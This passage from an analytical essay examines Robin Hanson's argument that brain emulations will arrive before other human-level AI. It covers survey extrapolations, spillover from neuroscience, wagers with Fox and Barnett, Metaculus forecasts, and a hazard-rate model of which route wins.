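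In 2019 Hanson explained why he distrusts the surveys. Researchers give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs than when asked when computers will be able to do almost everything, though the two should come close together. Hanson takes this as a sign that people are overconfident about anything distant and abstract. This is a fair reason to doubt the fifty-year figure, but the question "what percentage of the way to human level have we come?" is also distant and abstract, and its answer has no unit of measurement.

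The extrapolation has a worse problem than the sample. In the two decades before the poll, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Suppose that bought 5% of the distance. Nineteen more periods of the same kind would remain, and if each brought another thousandfold increase, the total growth would be

$$1000^{19} = 10^{57}$$

Evolution produced human brains with far less computation than that would supply. So either the remaining distance to human level is much shorter than it looks, or the percentage covered each year rises as computing grows. In the second case, if the distance covered doubled every five years, a subfield at 5% would reach human level in about 22 years, not 380.

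Hanson could reply that inputs won't keep growing like this. He expects hardware to improve more slowly than it used to, and he argues that extra research money usually buys less than proportionate progress. Alexander found that the study the book cites for this last point was about crop yields and government spending on agricultural research. Even if Hanson is right on both counts, a slowdown in computing is a reason to expect slower progress than before, but it doesn't justify extrapolating in a straight line from a period when computing was growing explosively.

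In the 2019 interview Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He considered AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players, an impressive jump but no bigger than earlier jumps in computing. He reasoned that progress mostly comes in many small steps. If AI could instead arrive in one great leap at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be half a percent every year. The chance of reaching human level in the next few years is much lower if progress comes in small steps and the field is still far from that level.

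That argument could be right about the steps but wrong about the distance. This premise has held up worst of the four, since language models were writing software and proving new theorems within fifteen years of the poll's first answers, which is very hard to reconcile with a pace of 5–10% every twenty years.

### Emulation without a theory of intelligence

Not needing a theory would give emulation an advantage even if AI were moving faster than Hanson thought, but the advantage is limited because builders still have to know which details of the brain matter.

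It shrinks further if the emulation has to be cheap. Hanson argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson expected the first builders to try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane, and to quickly make it cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that proposing a "whole-bird emulation" is very different from proposing to make the copied bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it flies.

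Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would come from removing what was unnecessary. This is reasonable, since a team can remove a chemical from the model and see whether behaviour changes without understanding why. But the first working emulation could then come years before the first one worth employing, which matters if cost is part of the test of which technology came first.

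The estimate of a century for emulation also rests on weaker evidence than the estimate for AI. Alexander points out that Hanson did not ask any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. Hanson writes in the book that it "seems plausible" that enough progress will come in roughly a century, and cites a few enthusiastic futurists. For AI, he asked researchers how far they had come and extrapolated from their answers. If he had asked people working on worm emulation the same question, the method might well have produced centuries for emulation too, since Alexander thought that even copying a worm was going badly.

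The two routes also differ in when they become profitable. The futurist Calum Chace suggested that developers would produce better and better approximations to a person. Hanson's *Chace on Age of Em* agrees that imperfect emulations will come first but says they will be much less useful at most jobs. He compares them to people on recreational drugs, who are very good emulations of their normal selves but far less valuable to an employer.

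If he is right, emulation research earns little from replacing workers until it is almost finished. But machine learning has produced saleable products at every stage, and income from each stage can pay for the next. This difference in funding favours machine learning even if emulation is the easier problem, and Hanson's comparison of technical difficulty leaves it out.

### How emulation research could help a rival win

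Emulation and brain-inspired AI rely on much of the same science, but brain-inspired AI may need less of it. This creates what people sometimes call a spillover problem:

1. A scan doesn't show which details matter or how each part of the brain changes with experience, so the builders of an emulation have to find out.
2. In finding out, they discover how the brain learns.
3. Brain-inspired AI needs those learning methods but not anyone's memories, and engineers can substitute inventions of their own for parts of the brain they don't understand.
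4. So scientists will know enough to build brain-inspired AI before they know enough to emulate a person.
5. Somebody will then build it.

If this is correct, serious progress towards emulation would make emulation less likely to come first. The first system to reach human level could be quite unlike today's language models, but it wouldn't be an emulation.

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman hoped emulation would come first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon argued that emulations would be safer than other AI because people already know roughly what human minds are like. She was least sure whether anyone could arrange for emulation to come first.

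Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Salamon thought that hardware would be hard to influence, that automation could speed up imaging, and that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. More money could therefore speed up emulation. But advances in all three areas also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

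A more recent forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, says that brain-like AI would come before whole brain emulation. Its author expects any emulation project to produce partial brain emulations first, meaning anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful. A very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. Many partial emulations are possible because an emulation has many components and researchers can make partial progress on each. Some brain areas are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rarer, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. The easy parts will be available long before the hard ones, and AI developers can use them without waiting for the rest.

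Researchers already have reasons to build parts of a brain. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) describes Koene's field as including neural interfaces and neuroprostheses, devices that replace a damaged part of the nervous system. Restoring a lost function requires a good model of one region rather than of a whole person.

The essay's author fears that better AI would wipe out humanity, and concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the emulation problem would be "quite bad". The argument shows that AI developers would probably get something useful out of partial emulations, but not that it would be enough to take them to human level, so it doesn't settle which technology would come first. The author also thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. If so, AI developers would get little help from partial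 emulations without someone paying for a large project aimed specifically at emulation, but emulation wouldn't advance much without that project either.

Some people raised a related worry with Hanson, that once emulations existed, researchers could inspect their circuits, experiment on them and quickly work out how to build AI. He replied in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that it is very hard to learn to program by looking at somebody else's tangled code, and he doubted that inspection would even double the rate of progress. A partial emulation would give researchers less to study than a finished one, so if he is right, it should help AI research even less.

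A critic on a mailing list objected in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that the brain, unlike tangled software, is highly modular, so people could pick out the parts they wanted. Hanson answered that nobody had shown brains to be more modular than most software.

But his answer creates a difficulty for his own side, because if brains are too tangled for researchers to learn much from them, the builders of an emulation will also struggle to learn which details they can leave out. The spillover objection and the premise that emulation needs no theory therefore both depend on the same question of how much understanding an emulation requires. If it requires very little, there isn't much to spill over, but if it requires a lot, AI developers will probably be able to use that understanding first.

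Doing the work in a different order might reduce the spillover. The wiring of an adult cortex mostly reflects what the brain has learned and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned, so mapping that wiring may not help AI developers much. The forum essay partly accepts this and makes a tentative exception for connectome research that doesn't try to work out how the brain learns.

Suppose scientists had complete maps of human brains before anyone understood how the brain learns. Once someone worked that out, an emulation might follow quickly, at close to the same time as brain-inspired AI. The AI might still come first, because some memories could depend on chemistry that the maps omit, and because AI developers could use artificial substitutes that a faithful copy of a person would not allow.

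The other possible remedy is for one large, well-funded project to keep its partial results secret until it has a complete emulation. The forum essay describes this as somewhat implausible.

### Training a model on brain recordings

Some supporters of emulation propose using machine learning itself to emulate a brain without understanding how it works. They would record a great deal of a person's brain activity and behaviour and train a network to predict what comes next in both. The network would then run on its own predictions. The training might need relatively little compute, because training a model to imitate an existing trained system is often easier than training one from scratch.

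The result would be hard to count as an emulation because, like a language model trained on a diary, it would learn only from what was recorded. Wearable sensors also miss most of the signals between the brain and the rest of the body, such as hormone levels, hunger and pain, which strongly affect what people want.

It isn't clear that training networks on brain recordings would reach human level first. If large networks can reach human level at all, a developer who wanted a capable machine would probably train them on text and video, which are abundant, rather than on brain recordings, which are scarce and expensive. If they can't, adding brain data may not fix the problem.

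In a more modest version, the builders copy whatever they can measure directly and use machine learning only to find values for the rest. The forum essay mentions two fruit fly models from 2024 whose makers set some parameters by training on behaviour or task performance. Zanichelli and colleagues think that models with few biological assumptions could in theory do well in small animals, where researchers can record large amounts of data from single neurons. They expect that such recordings will never be feasible in humans.

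The forum essay's author objects that it is much easier to find a part that works than to find the one humans have. A model with trained substitutes might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then slowly drift as its non-human learning methods take effect. The more gaps the builders fill with such substitutes, the more the project becomes machine learning with some brain data added. If such a hybrid reached human level first, both sides could claim it as a success for their approach.

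### How long emulation's lead would last

Even if emulations did come first, they might not stay ahead for long. In a 2008 post, Hanson assumed emulations with no other kind of machine intelligence. Shulman, who commented on the post and wrote guest posts for the debate, asked when ordinary AI would arrive. He imagined emulated researchers who could do a hundred years of study in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He doubted they would need more than a month to build superhuman AI, especially with working brain emulations to experiment on.

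Shulman also gave a simple model of emulations improving their own software. Let $s$ be the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, $h$ the amount of hardware, and $e(s)$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

If efficiency rises in proportion to past research, $s$ doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times faster. If efficiency rises more slowly, growth gradually slows. If it rises faster, growth explodes. Steady doubling therefore requires exact proportionality. Shulman thought that a government could set off explosive growth by suddenly giving the project a large share of a nation's computers.

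*Researcher Returns Diminish* is Hanson's fullest answer to this kind of worry. He measures the distance to AI in doublings of the world economy, which currently take about fifteen years each. Three centuries of AI research at past rates would therefore span twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway, ten remain, and an economy of emulations that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Most emulations would run fast enough to experience a century or more per doubling, so those ten months would feel to them like at least a thousand years.

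He then addresses a more extreme claim, which he attributes to his critics. A million emulated researchers, each a hundred times as good as average and a million times as fast as a human, would replace the thousand or so people who have worked on AI at any one time. Progress would be a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson replies that a researcher running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this team would be as expensive as a trillion human-speed emulations. He adds that past success doesn't show that copies of a star researcher would do equally well on other problems. He also says that where economists have measured it, research progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers.

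The square root helps him less than it might seem to, because the square root of a hundred billion is still about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of work would take only about eight hours. His point about cost is much stronger. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford such a team, and that growth would be part of the age of emulations.

None of this directly affects the claim that emulation comes first, since a lead of one day would make it true, but it does affect how much the claim matters. Hanson's estimate of ten remaining doublings comes from the same poll as his estimate that human-level AI is centuries away. If AI is much nearer than the poll implies, then even if emulation arrived first, other AI might follow only months later.

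### What each premise predicts

If machine learning reached human level first, that would show that Hanson was wrong about the order, but not which of his premises was wrong. For example, emulation might need no theory of intelligence and still come second because scanning took too long. The premises lead to different predictions, and people can check some of them before either technology reaches human level.

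| Premise | What to expect if it is true | What to expect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The mind holds vast evolved detail that matters for intelligence | AI gains abilities one at a time, each through separate work | One general method improves many abilities together |
| Copying that detail is cheaper than rebuilding it | AI without a brain scan stays confined to jobs that people redesign around it | AI without a brain scan fits into existing jobs |
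| AI software advances slowly | Subfields as defined in 2012 move another 5–10% by 2032 | Several of them reach human level by then |
| Emulation needs no theory of intelligence | Scans and cell models yield faithful copies of small brains that nobody can yet explain | Copies of small brains fail until someone explains how those brains work |

In 2019 Hanson said he could change his mind about the first row if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or signs of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He thought the evidence on brains supported his view, since the literature on human uniqueness suggested several modest improvements and no new design. Training large networks on text is a good candidate for an innovation that improved a whole system. It improved translation, programming, question answering and mathematics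 together, and few researchers in 2012 would have expected one method to do all of that.

The second row is hard to test cleanly, because an AI system might fit existing jobs thanks to human detail it absorbed from its training data. That would support Hanson's view that inheriting human detail is useful, and count only against his assumption that inheriting it requires a brain scan. The poll is much easier to repeat, as long as whoever repeats it follows his rule and asks about each subfield as people defined it at the start.

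Evidence on the last row will have to come from animals. The long struggle to copy the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring has not been a fair test of Hanson's argument, because his premise requires good models of every type of cell as well as the wiring, and for most of that time nobody had those models. A fair test would use an animal for which researchers had both the wiring and the models. If the copy then behaved and learned like the original, and its makers still could not explain how, Hanson would have been right about emulation even if he was wrong about AI.

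## Bets on which route wins, and how to define the winner

Experiments on animals can test whether Hanson is right about emulation, but not which route will reach human level first. Hanson has bet money on that question. He and his opponents had to define a win for emulation, so the terms of their bets are attempts to make the claim that emulation will come first testable. The same outcome could be scored differently under different terms, and under two sets of terms Hanson could win even if machine learning had reached human level years before any emulation.

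### Hanson's bet with Joshua Fox

In August 2013, Hanson made a bet with Joshua Fox, who writes about AI risk. As Hanson announced it, the bet will be settled when human-level or smarter machines first routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Computing power is measured in gate operations (elementary logical steps) per second, and each human brain counts at its equivalent. If AI "closely based on or derived from emulations of human brains" controls more of the machines' share at that time, Fox pays Hanson. If other AI controls more of it, Hanson pays Fox. They bet at even odds, and the loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet is worth by then.

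Soon afterwards they added a clause for outcomes that are neither clearly emulation nor clearly something else. It describes a spectrum from "an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain" to "general algorithms of the sort that typically appear in AI journals today". Hanson wins if the actual outcome is closer to the emulation end.

The bet is void if its terms make little sense by the time they apply. That could happen if it becomes too hard to say:

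- whether the machines' intelligence is general or human-level,
- whether it is based on emulation,
- which devices contain computing power,
- which devices control which others.

Hanson and Fox intend to tolerate modest ambiguity. They named no judge, and a commenter on Hanson's blog objected that the bet depends entirely on each man trusting the other to apply the criteria honestly. The void conditions are sensible, but they cancel the bet in the cases people would argue about most, such as a hybrid system or a machine whose human-level status is in dispute. The bet therefore only partly follows Popper's advice to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

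Computing power is also an odd measure of which route has won, because emulations probably need more of it than trained systems. If an em needed a thousand times as much computing power as a trained system to do the same work, Hanson could win with ems doing little more than a thousandth of the machines' work.

"Control" is unclear too. When Fox announced the bet in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a reader asked what happens if humans control the machines. The sensible reading is that a machine controls the computer it runs on even if it takes orders from a person. Otherwise, obedient AI could do all the world's work without triggering the bet.

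### Hanson's bet with Matthew Barnett

Hanson made a later bet with Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting. They will judge it when labour force participation in the United States falls below 10%. Hanson wins if em-like AI then contributes more to GDP than other AI does. The participation rate has stayed above 60% for decades, so a fall below 10% would mean the end of paid work for nearly everyone.

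This is much easier to observe than a comparison of computing power, because the government already publishes the participation rate. But the labour force includes unemployed people looking for work. If machines took almost every job and most people kept applying for new ones, participation would stay high and nobody could settle the bet. The rate also covers retired people, so ageing lowers it, though hardly to 10%. A 2026 wager on AI's economic effects, quoted by the forum user zeshen, avoids both problems by counting only people aged 25 to 54 and setting a separate limit for unemployment. It also sets the date for checking the result, 14 February 2029.

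Deciding the winner would be harder than spotting the trigger, because nobody publishes GDP by type of AI, and GDP values output at the price people pay for it. If trained systems became so abundant that their work cost almost nothing, they might add less to measured GDP than a smaller number of expensive ems, even while doing far more work, which is another way Hanson could win.

Barnett posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether Hanson will win the bet. In October 2024, 71 forecasters collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance.

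### The Metaculus question

The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* tests the priority claim more directly, because it is about reaching human level rather than dominating the economy. It resolves yes if somebody creates a viable emulated human before any other human-level digital intelligence exists. "Viable" means functioning, lasting and sane, and the emulation must directly simulate the connectome along with as much physical detail as proves necessary. To count as human-level, the other intelligence must equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities".

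Bettors could dispute the meaning of "most or all". A trained system that surpassed people at most core abilities but failed badly at one would win under "most" but not under "all". Emulation has an easier test, since a sane, working copy of an ordinary person is enough.

| | Trigger | How emulation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Fox | Machines control more computing power than humans | Emulation-based AI controls more of the machines' share |
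| Hanson and Barnett | US labour force participation falls below 10% | Em-like AI contributes more to GDP |
| Metaculus | Either route reaches human level | A viable emulated human comes first |

The community forecast on *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) was 1% in October 2025, from 434 forecasters. A similar Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, had a forecast of 0.5% from 92 forecasters in 2026.

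These forecasters expect brain emulation to come, but decades after other human-level AI. On Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), their estimate in October 2025 was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The 2026 estimate for other human-level AI was November 2030.

Metaculus will mark the question as ambiguous if neither route has succeeded before 1 January 2060. Before an edit in October 2018, that outcome would have counted as a no. The 1% forecast is now the chance that emulation comes first, given that one of the two succeeds before 2060. It therefore leaves out futures in which AI turns out to be very hard, where emulation has the most time to catch up.

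Eth, who used to be more optimistic about emulation coming first, gave estimates that show how much a cut-off date can matter. Commenting on Harlan Stewart's play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, he put the chance of emulation coming first at around 3%, mostly on long timelines. He gave about a 1% chance of emulation coming first and arriving by 2053, and tentatively a 60% chance of AGI by then. These estimates imply that if either arrives by 2053, the chance of emulation coming first is a bit under 2%, compared with about 3% without a cut-off.

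Stewart's market had a different condition, that no other human-level AI has come first. Eth divided his 1% by the 40% chance of no AGI and got 2.5%, while the market stood at 38%. Some traders may have disagreed with him, but others may have missed the difference in the condition. Eth himself had to ask Stewart whether it would count as a yes if an emulation came first and other AI followed before 2053 (it would). A price from a market with little trading is also weak evidence of what informed people believe.

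### What the odds imply

In a 2016 post, *Idea Talkers Clump*, Hanson answered people who were angry with him for studying the wrong scenario. He estimated that AI based on explicit code, including machine learning, was getting at least a hundred times as much attention as emulation. He very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first, and offered a bet at ten-to-one odds: he would collect $1,000 if emulation came first and pay $100 if other AI did.

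Let $p$ be the chance that ems come first, $W$ what Hanson wins in that case and $L$ what he loses otherwise. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

$$pW = (1-p)L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{L}{L+W}$$

This gives 100/1,100, or 1/11, for the 2016 offer. One reader countered with odds of 100 to 1, under which Hanson would lose only $10 if other AI came first.

| Bet or offer | Hanson loses | Hanson wins | Break-even chance of ems first |
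|---|---|---|---|
| With Fox, 2013 | The fund's value | The fund's value | 50% |
| Hanson's offer, 2016 | $100 | $1,000 | 1/11, about 9% |
| The reader's counter-offer | $10 | $1,000 | 1/101, about 1% |

Hanson's 2016 offer shows only that he put the chance of ems winning above about 9%, so the table doesn't show his confidence falling from 50% to 9% in three years. Someone who thinks ems have a 55% chance should be glad to bet on them at even odds and even happier to bet at 10 to 1. Hanson chose the 2016 odds to make a point about attention. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still believed in 2024 that ems would arrive before other forms of *cheap* AGI.

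Marcus made a bet at the same ratio with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI systems can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus should expect to come out ahead on average if he thinks AI has more than a 1/11 chance of failing. The announcement says that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't indicate that Marcus lacks confidence. That is correct, because someone certain that AI would fail should also take this bet.

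The reader's counter-offer is strange if the purpose was to make money. Anyone who gives ems a 1% chance should expect to gain about $89 from Hanson's original offer:

$$0.99 \times \$100 - 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 = \$89$$

The same person would expect to gain almost nothing from the counter-offer, while still risking $1,000. The reader presumably wanted to show his confidence, which is a common reason to bet.

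### Why a bet may not reveal a belief

Even the 50% in the Fox bet is only approximate, because the stake is a share fund and the fund may be worth different amounts depending on who wins. Write $V_e$ for its value if ems win and $V_a$ for its value if other AI wins. Hanson then breaks even at

$$p = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_e}$$

If he expects the fund to be worth three times as much in an em economy as in the alternative, he should accept the bet even if he gives ems only a 25% chance. However, money is worth less to a winner who is already rich, which pushes the other way. A fixed dollar sum could become too small to matter. *Explosive Growth Bet*, which describes a separate wager involving Barnett, explains that this wager also uses the S&P because $2,000 "will be a trivial sum in 2043" if growth explodes.

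The timing of a bet's payments can matter more than the bettors' beliefs. In a 2017 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan described a bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world still exists. For Caplan, it was mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 by then. Someone in Yudkowsky's position could accept the bet just to get a loan on those terms.

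Refusing a bet doesn't reveal much either. Hanson offered $10,000 at even odds on what a survey would find about how people regard characters that act like ems. Caplan declined on Econlib (2017) because he didn't trust research on such an odd topic, saw little connection between the survey and how people would treat ems, and thought survey answers would predict little about behaviour. He offered instead to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would let an AI quit its job. A reader pointed out that distrusting the existing study was a reason to take the bet, because a bigger survey should then expose the error.

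The rules of a betting site can also keep people who disagree from betting. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern found about 41 open bets on the site Long Bets that he expected to profit from by taking the other side, but few or none of the people he approached accepted. He attributes this mostly to the site allowing only even odds and paying no return on the stakes while a bet is open. At even odds, someone who gives emulation a 9% chance has no reason to bet on it, even against someone who gives it 1%.

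Finally, the bet might not pay out normally. Fox's examples include human extinction, an extreme utopia, and a future in which someone has copied the bettors' minds thousands of times. Ordinary death is a more likely problem. One of Fox's readers pointed out that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is really a bet that either humanity goes extinct or the bettor dies before then. Hanson said in 2016 that he was willing to end a bet when one side died or to commit their descendants to it. The *Bets Registry*, by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists Hanson's bet with Fox under "decided eventually".

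### Hard cases for the definitions

The definition of an em can change the odds someone is willing to give. The reader who made the 100-to-1 offer asked Hanson about a firefighter's em whose makers had removed its pain, fear of death, need for sleep and all interests except fighting fires. He would give those odds on $10 if Hanson agreed that this was no longer an em. Hanson disagreed, writing in the comments on *Idea Talkers Clump* that an AI that started from a working simulation of a particular human brain is still an em even after substantial modification.

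Here is how five awkward cases would probably come out:

| Case | Metaculus question | Hanson–Fox bet |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily edited em | Settled before the editing | Emulation |
| Network trained on brain recordings | Other AI | Probably other AI |
| Brain-inspired AI | Other AI | Depends on how much wiring it copies |
| Language model trained on human writing | Other AI | Other AI |
| Emulation built by an earlier AI | Other AI | Whichever controls more computing power at the trigger |

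Hanson's rule about origins is clear and fits the phrase "derived from" in the Fox bet, but it becomes less convincing the more an emulation is edited. After enough changes, the firefighter might share little more than a few inherited circuits with its source, and the spectrum clause could then favour Fox. This hardly matters on Metaculus, because the first working emulation would settle the question before anyone could edit it.

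A network trained on a person's brain recordings raises the reverse problem. It learns from one particular brain, but its structure and training method come from AI journals. Nobody has copied the person's cell connections, so Metaculus's definition would exclude it, and it seems closer to Fox's end of the spectrum. Hanson could still argue that it simulates "the details of a particular human brain", which is how he described the starting point for an em. Barnett's definition leaves much less room for that argument. It comes from a separate market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?*, and requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's synapses, neurons and glial cells (non-neuronal support cells). The price there was 10%, but the result depends only on whether uploading arrives before 2040, even if other AI arrives first.

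Hanson thought people could tell an em from a brain-inspired design without a formal definition, because the difference "should be plenty clear enough". That is true of extreme examples, but another reader of his 2016 post pointed out that some ordinary neural networks are loosely modelled on the visual cortex, organise themselves in similar ways and can predict the activity of neurons in primates. A third offered to let Hanson win if wiring from a sliced or scanned human brain made *any* contribution. That rule is far too loose to support the priority claim, because a trained system that borrowed one small circuit from a connectome would count as a victory for emulation.

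The language model is the easiest case to classify because it involves no scan, so Hanson loses under every set of terms. It may also be the hardest to interpret, since a win for language models would refute Hanson's prediction but not all of his reasoning about inherited detail. None of the bets separates the prediction from that reasoning.

### Ability and dominance can have different winners

The last row of the table depends entirely on the trigger. Suppose a trained system reaches human level in 2030 and then spends years helping neuroscientists, who produce cheap ems in 2045. When participation falls below 10% in 2050, the ems are contributing more to GDP than trained systems. On Metaculus, emulation would have lost in 2030. Hanson would still win his bet with Barnett, and he could also win his bet with Fox if machines didn't overtake humans in computing power until after the ems had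 spread.

Metaculus forecasts from 2026, made by only 28 people, suggest that the gap between the triggers could be long. Forecasters expected 39.7% of the US population to be in work five years after AGI, and even the bottom of their range was 17.7%. Labour force participation can't be lower than the share of people in work, because everyone with a job is in the labour force. So if these forecasts are right, the Barnett bet would still be open five years after the Metaculus question had closed.

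The same site's forecasters gave a 4.5% chance that human mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI, several times the chance they gave it of happening before AGI. This may help explain why Hanson was given a 3% chance of winning the Barnett bet in 2024, while emulation was given a 1% chance of being first a year later. However, different people made the two forecasts, and opinions may have shifted in between.

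Emulation could also reach human-level ability first but not become dominant. Forecasters on Metaculus expected an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,620. At that price, a laboratory could prove that it had copied a person, but no employer would hire the copy. If ordinary AI reached human level a few years later at a tenth of a human wage, both of Hanson's bets would resolve in its favor. The priority claim would still be true, because it concerns only the order of arrival.

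A bet can use an economic trigger that occurs before the end of work. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bettors will likely live to see the result, and they have named the statistic that decides it. The bet doesn't depend on which kind of AI causes the growth, but Hanson and an opponent could use the same trigger and add a rule about the AI's origins.

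Hanson has already lost one bet, that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. A 2020 Metaculus question on whether he would win resolved as no. The loss counts against his expectations about how fast AI would become useful, but it is not evidence about how fast emulation is progressing.

A commenter on Fox's announcement suggested a way to bet on which route comes first without waiting for either technology. In 2040, Fox and Hanson could ask twenty younger people whose judgement they already respected in 2013 which route they think is more likely to come first. This would measure informed opinion rather than the outcome, and the question may already be settled by 2040. But it would have given both men a result to learn from on a fixed date, even if human-level machines were still a century away.

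## Estimating the winner before either route arrives

We may not know for decades which route reaches human level first, but people have to decide much sooner which research to fund and which forecasts to believe. Evidence about when either route will arrive changes the odds. For example, emulation becomes more likely to come first if someone builds a faster brain scanner or if a run of language models disappoints. A simple probability model turns beliefs about the two arrival dates into a chance that emulation comes first.

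### The race as two arrival times

Let $f_E(t)$ be the probability density of emulation reaching human level at time $t$, and let $S_M(t)$ be the probability that machine learning has still not got there by then. Suppose for now that the two arrival times are independent, so that learning one date would tell us nothing about the other. Then

$$P(\text{emulation first}) = \int_0^\infty f_E(t)\, S_M(t)\, dt$$

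The integral multiplies the chance that emulation arrives at each moment by the chance that machine learning is still short of human level then, and adds up the results.

The simplest case has constant hazard rates, meaning that each route has the same chance of arriving every year, given that it has not arrived yet. If emulation's hazard is $e$ and machine learning's is $m$, the integral becomes

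$$\int_0^\infty e\,\exp(-et)\,\exp(-mt)\, dt = \frac{e}{e+m}$$

If both hazards are 1% a year, emulation has a 50% chance of being first. If machine learning's hazard rises to 10%, emulation's chance falls to 1/11, or about 9%, even though emulation is as close as before. This chance depends only on the ratio of the hazards, so rates of 0.1% and 1% would also give 9%, but the expected wait for a winner would be ten times as long.

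Constant hazards are convenient to assume but fit emulation poorly. Metaculus's median dates are about 47 years after the end of 2026 for the first full human emulation and about 4 years after it for other human-level AI. With constant hazards, those waits give emulation a 4/(4 + 47), or about 8%, chance of arriving first, compared with the site's direct forecast of 1%.

One reason for the gap is that a constant hazard makes emulation as likely next year as in 2070, when nobody can yet scan a whole human brain in enough detail. Suppose emulation has no chance at all for the first $D$ years and a constant hazard after that:

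$$P(\text{emulation first}) = \exp(-mD)\,\frac{e}{e+m}$$

If $D$ is 15 years and both medians stay the same, emulation's chance drops to about 0.8%. The forecasters may have had other reasons for their 1%, and different people answered the different questions, but such a delay is enough to explain most of the difference.

### What a stall would do

Nobody knows the true hazards, and uncertainty about them affects the odds in a way that is easy to get wrong. Suppose emulation has a hazard of 2% a year. Machine learning is either easy, with a hazard of 20%, or hard, with a hazard of 0.5%, and someone thinks these equally likely. Emulation's chance of being first is then

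$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.20} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.005} \approx 0.45$$

Averaging machine learning's two hazards first would understate emulation's chance. The average is 10.25%, which would give emulation only a 16% chance. Emulation gets most of its chance from the possibility that machine learning is hard, in which case emulation wins 80% of the time. Even if machine learning were certain to succeed tomorrow in the easy case, emulation would still have a 40% chance overall.

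Suppose ten years pass and neither route arrives. This had an 11% chance of happening if machine learning was easy and a 78% chance if it was hard. The likelihood ratio is about 7, so the probability that machine learning is hard should rise from 50% to 88%, and emulation's chance of being first rises to about 71%.

| Years with neither | Chance that machine learning is hard | Chance that emulation is first |
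|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% |
| 20 | 98% | 79% |

Emulation has made no progress in this example, since its hazard is 2% throughout. It becomes the favourite only because its rival looks worse.

Nobody should assume in advance that the stall will happen, though. At the start, the same assumptions give a 43% chance that machine learning reaches human level first within ten years, a 13% chance that emulation does, and a 44% chance that neither arrives within that time. The starting estimate of 45% already allows for all three outcomes.

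The estimate also depends heavily on the even odds between easy and hard. Someone who starts with only a 10% chance that machine learning is hard should give emulation a 16% chance of arriving first, rising to 40% if ten years pass with neither. Two people who start with different odds can therefore both update correctly on the same ten years and still disagree about which route is more likely to arrive first.

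### Koene's case for a hedge

Koene (2024) argues that a possible stall is a reason for more emulation research. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought AGI would probably either arrive within the decade or take much longer.

Aschenbrenner reasoned about effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. At its best, Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) delivered a factor of 10 to 30 per decade. He expected AI developers to increase effective compute by a factor of about 100,000 in four years and more than ten billion over the decade, but he thought much of this could happen only once. Developers could go from spending a million dollars on a model to building computing clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. After that, spending could grow only about as fast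 as the economy. Chipmakers could also specialise their chips for AI, but would then gain little from specialising them further.

Koene considers what would happen if clusters of that size don't produce AGI. He thinks further scaling would then be unlikely to be cost-effective compared with, for example, hiring human researchers. Progress would depend on new ideas about algorithms, which might have to come from the human brain. He concludes that anyone who wants to hedge their bets for the next decade should work on emulation now.

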